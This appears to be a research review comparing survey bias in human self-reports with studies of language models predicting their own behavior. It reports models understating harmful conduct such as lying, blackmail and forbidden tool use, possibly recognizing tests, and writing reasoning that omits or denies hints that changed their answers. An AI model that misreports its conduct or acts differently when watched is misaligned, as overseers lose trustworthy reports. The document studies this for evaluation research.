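The estimated share was about 4 percent for exam accuracy, about 10 percent for choosing wrong answers that earn more points, and about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules. The lack of a self-advantage is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge for exam accuracy, but it would be strong evidence in the airline test if the measurements were good enough.

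The airline test had only seven conditions for scoring, so one model's correlation could easily be high or low by chance. Even the models that received the "exact items" saw only the start of a long conversation. The test of demographic bias also had a large model-specific share and had more conditions, but the rates for five of the twelve entries were too noisy to use. So the evaluations with the largest model-specific shares were among the hardest to measure.

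Another approach is to remove the part of behavior that models share and see whether self-reports still predict the rest. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' average behavior, direct self-reports correlated with the remainder at 0.04 (interval −0.06 to 0.14). Predictions from the exact items did slightly better, at 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This small correlation could come from self-knowledge or from a skill at reading the items that the other models' average does not reflect.

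Kan and Pudney's housework data allow a rough comparison with people. Among people with similar characteristics, general estimates correlated with diaries at 0.35, so the estimates contained information about the individual as well as about people in similar circumstances. The human and model figures are not on the same scale, since the human figure compares people doing the same activity and the model figure compares situations for the same model.

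### What the study could have missed

Correlation can't measure whether a model correctly predicts that it never does something. GPT-5.5 used no forbidden tools in any of the scored conditions, so a prediction of 0 percent throughout would have been exactly right. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out such cases because there was no variation to predict. Their results are about whether models can predict when a behavior is more or less likely, and a model could fail at this but still correctly predict how often the behavior occurs overall.

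The small number of models also limits the conclusions about newer systems. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, the larger models' direct self-reports were 0.02 better than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement with scale is still possible.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, or it may know its tendencies but not report them honestly. Blandfort and Pawar could not detect changes in behavior caused by recognizing a test, and they could not fully rule out dishonest reports. They tried several ways of making it easier for models to admit their tendencies, which sometimes changed one model's answers but never worked across the group.

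### Evidence that models predict themselves better

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a much more favorable result by training models to make short predictions about their own output. Some questions gave a model the start of a sentence and asked for the second character of the text it would write next. Others asked whether its answer would be an even number or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

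Before training, GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6 percent, about what it would get by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained models on 30,000 examples of their own behavior and tested them on new sets of questions. They also trained other models on the same examples, so that each model could be compared with one that had equivalent evidence about it.

| Accuracy (%) | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
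|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, by about 15 points on average. General ability can't explain this, because a more capable model should have been better at predicting both. More training data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after 10,000 examples.

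In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any information about the change. On questions where its behavior had changed, it predicted the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. Its predictions therefore weren't just repeating what it had learned about itself in earlier training.

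The advantage did not extend to all behavior. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would change their own answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models knew little about whether they would give in to pushback.

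### Comparing a model with its near-twins

Llama may predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does simply because the two models differ in many ways. The same objection applies to Eva's diary. It fits her day better than an office worker's, but it might have fit the day of a neighbor with the same routine just as well.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured directly which of two nearly identical sentences a model assigned the higher probability, then asked the model which was the better English sentence. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

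On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of versions with a different random start. The match was weaker for very different models, as similarity alone would predict. After controlling for similarity, the researchers found that a model's answers had no further advantage in matching its own probabilities. They found the same when models chose the next word in a text, even in strings of random words where no choice was correct.

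This shows that a self-advantage over a very different model is not enough to establish introspection. It does not refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to describe themselves, and each model's answers agreed only weakly with its own probabilities, with correlations no higher than 0.25. The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behavior does not settle whether the model introspects, because the changed model is still more like itself than like its earlier version.

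*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. On this account, models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they can use their own learned concepts, but that does not show that they are aware of how they process information. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what a model will do. A model's prediction of its own behavior could be more useful than a very different model's prediction, but no more useful than a near-copy's.

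Later studies have also disagreed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its own behavior helps another model predict what the first will do. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which have no separate reasoning text to draw on. But the competing explanations came from different families, so similarity could again account for the advantage.

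*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting how a change to the prompt would affect their own behavior. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on examples like this, about themselves and about each other. When trained on the other's behavior, each model predicted it as well as the other model did.

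*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports mixed results on a similar task, estimating how likely an edit was to change an answer. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed a self-advantage when compared with each other. The evidence for a self-advantage is therefore strongest for simple features of short answers, and weak or inconsistent for the effects of hints, edits and pushback.

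### One answer or a rate across situations

People can tell which word they would write next by trying it in their head, but to say how often they give in to pressure, they have to think of many situations, judge what they would do in each and estimate an average.

A model may face the same difference. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the second character of its response to a prompt may work out the response internally and then read off that character. This would explain why it fails on stories, which are too long to work out before answering. Blandfort and Pawar add that a rate across many situations may not be represented anywhere in the model while it answers. The tendency exists in its weights, but the model would have to run through the situations to determine the rate. They offer this as a hypothesis.

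A rate for a single prompt falls between these cases. Binder and colleagues tested whether Llama could predict the spread of its answers as well as the most common one. For example, if it names a cat 60 percent of the time, a bear 30 percent and a bat 10 percent, it should predict that the second letter will be "a" 70 percent of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, even though the training examples contained only the most likely answer. Another model trained to predict Llama reached only 21.3.

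Without such training, even a strong model can be far off. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming problem was to use any of a list of common functions. Its answer was 92 percent, but only one of five solutions used any of them. If the true rate were 92 percent, a result that low would occur about once in 5,000 tries. The model's reasoning had included the alternative approach but wrongly treated it as rare.

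But the difficulty of averaging can't explain all the failures. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models the exact items, the models made a separate prediction for each one and the researchers did the averaging, yet the correlation was still only 0.24. Predicting a reaction to pushback seems hard even for a single question.

### Training on the model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether learning to predict single answers improves a model's knowledge of its general tendencies. They trained four models on 30,000 examples in the style of Binder and colleagues, then asked the models again about their behavior across situations.

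| Model | Accuracy on single answers (%), before and after | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8 → 73.6 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2 → 70.2 | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9 → 64.7 | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2 → 71.4 | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four became much better at predicting single answers, but their descriptions of their tendencies hardly improved. A high score on predicting single answers is therefore not evidence that a model can describe how it generally behaves.

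They also trained models on the rates themselves. A model saw several questions of one kind and had to say how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes", with its own measured rate as the correct answer. The test used new categories of questions and asked about a more individual tendency: how much more often the model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no".

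The models learned this well. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its behavior rose from 0.46 before training to 0.93 after. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

But training had also changed the behavior. The tendency shifted by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama and by between 4 and 12 points for the other three models. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions matched its old behavior (0.95) better than its current behavior (0.85). It is as if Daniel studied last month's diary to learn how much housework he does, and started doing a different amount as a result. A developer who trains a model this way has to measure its behavior again before judging whether the self-reports are right.

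A model's self-reports can also become better predictions after training without any improvement in self-knowledge. If training makes a model behave more like other models, a generic description will fit it better. Gemma-4-31B's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but the average behavior of other models also predicted Gemma's behavior better, by 0.12. That leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. For Llama, the same subtraction reduces the gain from 0.22 to 0.09.

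These gains did not carry over consistently to other evaluations. For example, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports about giving in to pushback and its behavior fell from −0.11 before training to −0.34 afterwards. The training taught models some facts about the kinds of behavior in their records, but not a general ability to describe themselves.

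## Experiments on how the question is put

The models Blandfort and Pawar tested gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. People similarly claim to do more of what others approve of, and less of what others disapprove of, than they actually do. Survey researchers call this *social desirability bias*. They disagree about why people overreport valued behavior. One explanation is that respondents want to impress the interviewer, in which case overreporting should disappear when they answer alone. Another is that they treat a question about what they did as a question about the kind of person they are, in which case overreporting should persist when they answer alone and depend on how much they value the behavior.

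### Churchgoing in polls and in church

For decades, about 40 percent of Americans told pollsters that they had been to church or synagogue in the past seven days. Hadaway and Marler (1998), in *Did You Really Go To Church This Week?*, describe how they and the sociologist Mark Chaves compared this figure with attendance counts from Protestant churches in one Ohio county and Catholic churches in 18 dioceses. In an average week, 20 percent of Protestants and 28 percent of Catholics attended, while the poll figures were 40 and 50 percent. The researchers later went to every scheduled mass in the Ohio county's 13 Catholic parishes and counted attendance. The counts implied that 24 percent of Catholics attended in an average week, but 51 percent of Catholics in a local poll said they had.

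Time diaries also give lower figures than direct questions. Presser and Stinson (1998), in *Data Collection Mode and Social Desirability Bias in Self-Reported Religious Attendance*, compared the two and found less churchgoing in the diaries, as Brenner and DeLamater (2016) report in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?*

Poll estimates of attendance could also be too high because religious people are more willing to take part. In *Does Survey Nonresponse Bias Estimates of Religious Service Attendance?*, Brenner (2019) tested this by sending interviewers to a sample of Boston-area households that had not responded to his survey. They reported attending about as often as the original respondents. Misunderstanding of the question explains even less. Some respondents counted weddings, choir practice or, in one case, mowing the church lawn as attendance, but they made up less than 2 percent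 of the people Hadaway and Marler polled.

Hadaway and Marler could identify who had misreported their attendance at a large evangelical church in the South. Most people who wrongly said they had attended in the past week also said they normally went every week. Those who normally went once a month or less correctly reported that they had not attended. One active church member told the researchers she would say yes to a pollster even if she had missed that week. She would not consider it a lie, because she thought counting her as a nonattender would be misleading.

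Her reasoning fits the identity explanation, but habit could produce the same pattern. Someone who goes most weeks and only vaguely remembers last Sunday will probably guess that they went.

### With and without an interviewer

The pollster PRRI asked separate random samples of Americans the same questions about religion by telephone and online. *I Know What You Did Last Sunday* reports that every subgroup inflated its religious participation. Grossman reports in the *Christian Century* that 15 percent of Catholics said by telephone that they did not go to church, compared with 33 percent online. Among adults under 30, the figures were 31 and 49 percent. The interviewer explanation predicts these gaps, although people who answer online surveys may also differ from those who answer the telephone.

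Experiments that randomly assign people to a method avoid this problem, but their results are less clear. Brenner and DeLamater cite one by the Pew Research Center in which telephone and web respondents reported similar church attendance. In another, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, questioned university graduates by different methods and compared their answers with university records. The presence of an interviewer affected reports of four undesirable things, such as failing grades or academic warnings, but not reports of five desirable ones, such as academic honors and donations. Two studies of voting, however, found more overreporting with an interviewer. Privacy therefore seems to help people admit to bad behavior more reliably than it stops them from claiming good behavior.

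Changing the question can reduce overreporting even when an interviewer is present. In Britain, Gallup asked people what they had done the previous weekend and offered a list that included watching television, taking a walk and going to church. About 14 percent chose church. The American question, which asks directly about attendance in the past seven days, gave 21 percent. Hadaway and Marler put actual attendance at around 10 percent, so the list removed about seven of the 11 excess points. Part of the reduction may be because the list covered only a weekend, while the direct question covered a whole week.

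Gallup has acknowledged that people may overreport churchgoing in a "perhaps unconscious" effort to match an ideal. This is close to the identity explanation, but it leaves open which feature of the question prompts the effort. Brenner and DeLamater tested whether naming the behavior prompts it.

### Five days of text messages

In February 2014, Brenner and DeLamater invited 1,200 randomly chosen undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest to join a "Student Daily Life Study" for $50. It began with a web survey of about 20 questions, most of them about libraries, campus events and similar topics to hide the researchers' interest in exercise. Students reported how many days they had exercised in the past seven, and how many of those days they had used the campus gyms. They also rated from 0 to 10 how important exercise, family, religion and other parts of their lives were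 to them.

For the next five days, the students sent a text message whenever they began a new activity, saying what it was and where. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the instructions. The directive version added one sentence in bold telling students that the researchers were "specifically interested in your physical fitness activities". The nondirective version did not single out exercise, though both versions included a gym visit in their sample messages.

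Students scan an identity card to enter the campus gyms, so the researchers could check the reports against entry records. Of the 390 students who completed the survey, 327 sent text messages, and 285 of those allowed access to their records. About half of these 285 received directive instructions, and the rest received nondirective ones. In a pilot study, an assistant watched people enter the gyms and confirmed that they scanned their cards and then exercised.

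| Average days with exercise | Student's report | Gym records |
|---|---|---|
| Web survey, campus gyms, past seven days | 1.74 | 1.08 |
| Text messages, campus gyms, next five days | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Web survey, anywhere, past seven days | 2.78 | no record |
| Text messages, anywhere, next five days | 1.14 | no record |

In each of the first two rows, the reports and records cover the same days. The survey answers were 61 percent too high, even though the students filled in the survey online without an interviewer. The reports sent by text message were only 8 percent too high, which could be due to chance.

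The survey and text totals cannot be compared directly, because the survey covers seven days and the texts cover five. Brenner and DeLamater contrast nearly three days of exercise in the survey with about one in the texts, which makes the gap look too large. Respondents reported exercise on 40 percent of days in the survey and 23 percent in the texts. The survey rate is still about 70 percent higher, but some of that gap could reflect real differences between the two periods.

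Students who claimed to have used the gyms but had no entry on record rated exercise as more important than did students who admitted not going. Their ratings were about as high as those of students whose visits the records confirmed. Brenner and DeLamater conclude that valuing exercise encourages people both to do it and to claim it, and that claiming it takes much less time, effort and money.

This is better evidence for identity than the church counts, because the researchers measured importance separately from behavior. But it doesn't rule out habit, since students who value exercise probably also exercise more in most weeks and may have answered from their usual routine.

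In an earlier version of the text-message study, which Brenner and DeLamater (2013) describe in *Paradata Correlates of Data Quality in an SMS Time Use Study*, students sent about 21 percent of their messages late. Some of the reports therefore depended on memory, though usually over a much shorter period than a week.

### Who exercised more when told the topic

Directive instructions could change what people do as well as what they report. A student who knows that researchers are interested in exercise could go to the gym more often over the next five days. This would be reactivity, and accurate messages would not prevent it.

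Brenner and DeLamater report that students with directive instructions had nearly 20 times the odds of exercising. That figure applies only to students who gave exercise an importance of zero. It comes from a statistical model in which the effect of the instructions depends on importance:

log of the odds ratio = 2.957 − 0.393 × importance

At an importance of zero, the odds ratio is e^2.957, or about 19. At 5 it is 2.7, and at 7.5 the effect disappears. At 10 the formula gives 0.4, but Brenner and DeLamater found no significant difference among students who valued exercise highly. The estimate at zero is very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.6 to 141.

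Odds ratios can make a difference seem larger than the probabilities do. For students at zero importance, the predicted probability of exercising during the five days was close to zero with nondirective instructions and almost 25 percent with directive ones.

Averaged over all students, the effect of the directive instructions was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.25, interval from about 0.8 to 2.0). The experiment suggests that naming exercise affected students who cared little about it, but does not show that it made students in general exercise more.

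Brenner and DeLamater had expected the opposite, that students who valued exercise would change their behavior. They suggest that the others felt they ought to exercise because they valued being students at a university where athletics mattered. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a new test.

It is also unclear whether behavior changed, because the analysis used exercise reported by text message rather than gym entries. A student who knew the topic might have mentioned a short run or sit-ups that another student would have left out. The texts closely matched the records, but that comparison covers only the campus gyms and combines both groups, so it does not rule this out.

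In a companion paper on religion, *Measurement Directiveness as a Cause of Response Bias*, Brenner and DeLamater (2016) asked some people to text specifically about their religious activities and others to text about all their main activities. They again concluded that drawing attention to the behavior is a cause of bias.

### Questions about "you" and about AI agents

Blandfort and Pawar compared models' self-reports with answers to the generic-agent question. The table shows how far each was, on average, from the measured behavior.

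| Behavior | Error when asked about itself (percentage points) | Error when asked about AI agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Picks wrong answers that earn more points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaks the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Uses forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Lies under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Resorts to blackmail, leaks or worse | −33 | −17 |
| Answers exam questions correctly | −8 | −15 |

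For the six harmful behaviors, the stated rates averaged 15 percentage points lower in answers about the model itself (95 percent interval 11 to 19). For exam accuracy, which reflects well on a model, the stated rate was 7 points higher. A measure of demographic bias with no clearly flattering direction showed no meaningful shift. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

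The more flattering answer was sometimes more accurate. When asked about giving wrong answers that earn more points, the models were almost right about themselves on average but far too pessimistic about AI agents. Across all the evaluations, asking about AI agents in general instead of the model itself reduced the average understatement from 19 points to 7, but it did not make individual predictions more accurate. The typical error, ignoring direction, was 25 points for questions about the model and 27 for questions about AI agents.

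The two questions had also differed in other parts of their wording, so Blandfort and Pawar ran a version that changed only the subject. When they asked about "you", 72 percent of the answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when they asked about a typical AI assistant. They read the replies that differed most and found that "would you" tended to produce a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while the generic question produced an estimate of frequency.

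This resembles Hadaway and Marler's account of regular churchgoers, who answer a question about last week with a statement about themselves. In both cases, the person or model may be sincerely answering a different question. A developer who wants a frequency could therefore ask how often AI agents in general do something, though the answer would contain no special information about the model being asked.

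### Naming the behavior more explicitly

A question might get a flattering answer simply because it doesn't make clear what the researcher is measuring. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with six small and mid-sized models by adding a description of how each evaluation worked. The description slightly improved the models' predictions of exam accuracy but often worsened their predictions of harmful behaviors.

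In the exam that offers more points for some wrong answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at first predicted that it would take the points 75 percent of the time on average. After reading a description that named the behavior as choosing a wrong answer for points, it predicted 0 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44 percent to 8 percent. In the evaluation of forbidden tools, five of the six models predicted 0 percent in every situation, even after reading how the pressure on them would increase.

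The description contained much more than a name for the behavior, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the incriminating words. More detail did not always increase understatement. When models were given the exact test items, their average understatement across all evaluations fell from 19 points to 9.

In the exam evaluation, however, the exact items increased the understatement from 2 points to 21. They also lowered the models' predictions about AI agents in general, from 31 points too high to 16 too low. So at least some of the effect of explicit detail did not come from asking the model about itself.

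### Questions that allow deniability

Survey researchers can ask about sensitive behavior without requiring anyone to admit to it. In a *list experiment*, half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30 percent of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which people did.

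Blandfort and Pawar gave models such lists in four evaluations, with 100 runs for each situation. The resulting estimates did not predict which situations produced more of the behavior. Their average correlation with measured behavior was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10.

*Randomized response* protects respondents by adding chance to their answers. Suppose people toss a coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 percent say yes, about 50 of those 60 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the estimated rate is 10/50, or 20 percent.

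With models, a version of this method worked in one case. How often one model chose the answer that offered deniability predicted when it would give in to pushback, with a correlation of 0.47. This signal was not an honest admission, and the researchers first needed other data to tell whether a higher score meant more of the behavior or less.

Neither promising anonymity nor phrasing the question in the third person helped. Llama 4 Maverick admitted to using forbidden tools in some situations when the question was in slang and included a clause suggesting that models do this all the time. These admissions correlated with its behavior at 0.47, but the same wording failed with other models. In general, wording that pushed models to admit more made their predictions worse, so a higher rate of admission is not evidence of a more honest report.

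When Blandfort and Pawar described two situations and asked in which one the model was more likely to act, the answers correlated with behavior at 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct questions. This may be because the model did not have to state an incriminating rate, or because comparisons are easier than estimates. However, this format cannot show how often the behavior happens.

### Answers that sound good

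Questionnaires can use the same idea by making respondents choose between equally attractive statements. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this with nine models playing 50 invented people with known personalities. The models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

When the models rated statements one at a time, their scores shifted strongly toward the desirable end under the second instruction. The shift was much smaller when they compared two statements of almost equal desirability, and their answers still largely reflected the assigned personalities. This shows that the comparison format limits deliberate faking, but not that it would make models more accurate about their own behavior, because the models were describing characters.

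Allowing neutral answers also affects the results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete scenarios. When models could decline to rank two values, the rankings they gave matched their choices much better. When they could also answer "depends" in the scenarios, many did so consistently, and the match fell to about zero or below. A low match can therefore come from the response options rather than from a contradiction between what a model endorses and what it does.

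Another indirect method did not work on models as it does on people. In a *vignette study*, respondents judge descriptions of people that vary in several ways at once, such as job, sex and nationality, which makes the study's purpose less obvious. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave the same vignettes to people and 11 models. German respondents felt more distant from Muslims and from people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models showed the reverse, rating people from Syria more favorably than people from Poland or Ukraine.

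The models still showed negative biases toward marginalized groups in less explicit tasks. Weeber and colleagues suspect that mentioning a marginalized group triggers the socially approved response that models learn after their initial training. The effect was particularly strong in instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. These findings concern judgments of other people, so they are only indirect evidence about self-reports.

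### When a model notices the evaluation

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that researchers are testing it. It is a form of reactivity if it changes the model's answers or behavior. Okada and colleagues cite 2024 work by Salecha and colleagues in which models recognized personality questionnaires as evaluations and shifted their answers toward more desirable personalities.

A change in behavior is harder to detect than a change in answers. In nine combinations of model and evaluation, the models Blandfort and Pawar tested never showed the harmful behavior in a scored situation. Eight of the nine involved the larger models. These models may be safer, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. In either case, a self-report of 0 percent would match their scored behavior.

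The same problem arises with the student who goes to the gym because of the study and truthfully reports it. Her report matches the entry record, but neither shows what she would have done in an ordinary week. A more accurate entry record would not help, because the existing one already correctly shows that she went.

Researchers could adapt Brenner and DeLamater's design to measure this. They could give a model the same task many times, add a sentence revealing the study's focus to a random half of the runs, and compare the logs. But a model can also recognize a test from the task itself, for example because it includes a conspicuous forbidden tool. If the model did so in every run, the two halves would show no difference.

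### Identity or training

The identity explanation is informative about students because it rests on a separate measurement. Students rated how important exercise is, not how often they exercised, and these ratings helped predict who would make a false claim. Blandfort and Pawar had no such measure for models. If the only evidence that a model has the identity of a good assistant is that it describes itself as one, then "identity" is just a label for that self-description and doesn't explain it.

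To show that identity explains a model's flattering self-reports, researchers would have to measure what the model values without relying on those reports, for example by observing its choices between competing goals. They could then test whether its self-reports are most flattering about the things it values most.

One finding already fits poorly with the idea that models protect their own image. Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to make predictions about one another, and all six gave the same denial about forbidden tools, whichever model the question named. The first-person style of the questions may have contributed, but a model protecting only its own image would have no reason to give that denial for the others.

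Training offers a simpler explanation. Developers train models to respond as helpful, harmless assistants, and a model that has learned to answer "I would not" to questions about lying may give that answer without using any information about its behavior. Such training should make different models describe themselves too favorably in similar ways, and they do. In one set of results on forbidden tools, a model's self-reports were off by an average of −32 points, and the average of other models' self-reports missed that model's behavior by the same amount. Deniability should also make little difference, because the model would be repeating a learned answer rather than hiding a known fact.

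If the training explanation is right, the flattering shift should be smaller in models that have not yet had assistant training. Weeber and colleagues' comparison gives some support for this, but none of these studies compared questions about "you" with questions about AI agents in such models. That comparison would be difficult because these models often fail to give a usable answer.

Researchers also need to specify the explanation's predictions in advance. Text about AI assistants contains both complaints and praise, so training could be used to explain almost any error after the fact. For example, the models in *AgentHabit* overstated how inconsistently they apply a user's requirements, which is an unflattering error.

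In Hadaway and Marler's data from San Francisco, Mass attendance in the archdiocese fell from 205,000 to 107,000 in the 35 years after 1961. Yet the share of Catholics there who said they attended was about the same in 1996 as in 1972. If training shapes a model's self-description separately from its behavior, the two could also diverge from one version to the next. A developer could test this by asking the same questions and running the same behavioral tests on every new version.

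## Reports of reasoning tested with planted causes

A camera can confirm that Daniel cooked on Tuesday instead of ordering pizza, but not that he did it to save money, as he might say. Researchers can still test such explanations by introducing a cause themselves. If people shown a pizza advertisement order pizza more often than people who weren't shown it, the advertisement affected some of them, whether or not they mention it.

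### Stockings and detergent

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used this method in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked people why they chose as they did, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

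In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and later answered unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, related word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from about 10 to 20 percent. The students seldom mentioned the words when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly about the words, about a third of the students said the words had probably influenced them.

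Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments and infer them from common ideas about what usually causes such behavior. Their main evidence came from comparing people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. In one study, participants judged a job applicant and explained what had affected their judgments. Observers who had only a description of the factors guessed what would matter, and they were about as accurate as the participants. An explanation can therefore be right without direct access to the cause, because the common idea behind it happens to be right.

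These experiments show an effect on a group, not on any particular person. About half of the people who said "Tide" after learning the word pair would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may have been the true reason for some of them. Nobody can observe what the same student would have said that afternoon without learning the word pair.

### A hint and a changed answer

With a model, researchers can run the same question with and without the suspected cause. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical procedure on 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 multiple-choice questions:

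1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random and ask again with a hint in its favor, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Keep the cases in which the model changed its answer to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The third step is not fully reliable, because a model's answer can also change by chance. To allow for this, a researcher could ask a model the same set of, say, 1,000 questions three times, first without a hint, then with one, and then without one again.

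| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers that changed to the hinted option when the hint was present | 240 |
| Of these, explanations that acknowledged the hint | 120 |
| Answers that changed to the same option in the second run without a hint | 40 |

The simple acknowledgment rate is 120/240, or 50 percent. But about 40 of the 240 answers would have changed anyway, so the hint caused about 200 of the changes. If all 120 acknowledgments came from those 200 cases, the rate is 60 percent. But a model might also mention a hint that made no difference. If it did so in all 40 of the other cases, only 80 acknowledgments came from the 200 cases, and the rate is 40 percent. The correct rate is therefore between 40 and 60 percent, assuming the hint never turned the model away from an option it would otherwise have chosen.

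More runs give a better estimate of how often a model would choose the hinted answer without the hint. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) asked three small models each question 200 to 500 times with a hint and as many times without. On average, the hint multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by about the same factor whatever its starting probability, unless that answer was already very likely or very unlikely. If the factor were four, an answer that the model gives 10 percent of the time without a hint would rise to 31 percent, and about a third of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway. An answer that starts at 50 percent would rise to 80 percent, and more than 60 percent of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway. In the second case, most explanations that leave out the hint could be accurate.

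*CRoS* (2026) avoids much of this problem. It uses only questions that the model first answered correctly, hints at a wrong answer, and has the model write its own answer instead of choosing from four options. A model writing its own answer is unlikely to arrive at the hinted one by chance.

A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced its answer. Guo and colleagues attributed hints to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. Hints attributed to the dog shifted answers almost exactly as much as those attributed to the friend. In two of the models, a hint raised the odds of the suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as never correct. An explanation could therefore mention the dog's hint and dismiss it, even though the hint had affected the answer.

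### How often models acknowledge the hint

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 toward wrong answers, for example by showing them solved problems in which the correct option was always "A". Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews research in which some later reasoning models denied seeing hints that had changed their answers.

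Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young more recently found higher rates, averaging 70 percent across 10,276 changed answers and ranging from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

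This isn't clear evidence of progress, because Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 75 percent, nearly double the earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the grader defined acknowledgment more broadly.

The type of hint and the grading method both made a large difference. The table compares two grading methods. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other, a mixed method, accepted any matching keyword, such as "professor", and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

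| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to the judge (%) | Acknowledged, according to the mixed method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36 | 69 |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 54 | 97 |
| A data tag gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 70 | 60 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 78 | 81 |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79 | 88 |

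The models almost always mentioned the professor, but according to the judge, only about half of the explanations gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The rest may have mentioned the professor and then argued for the same option on other grounds.

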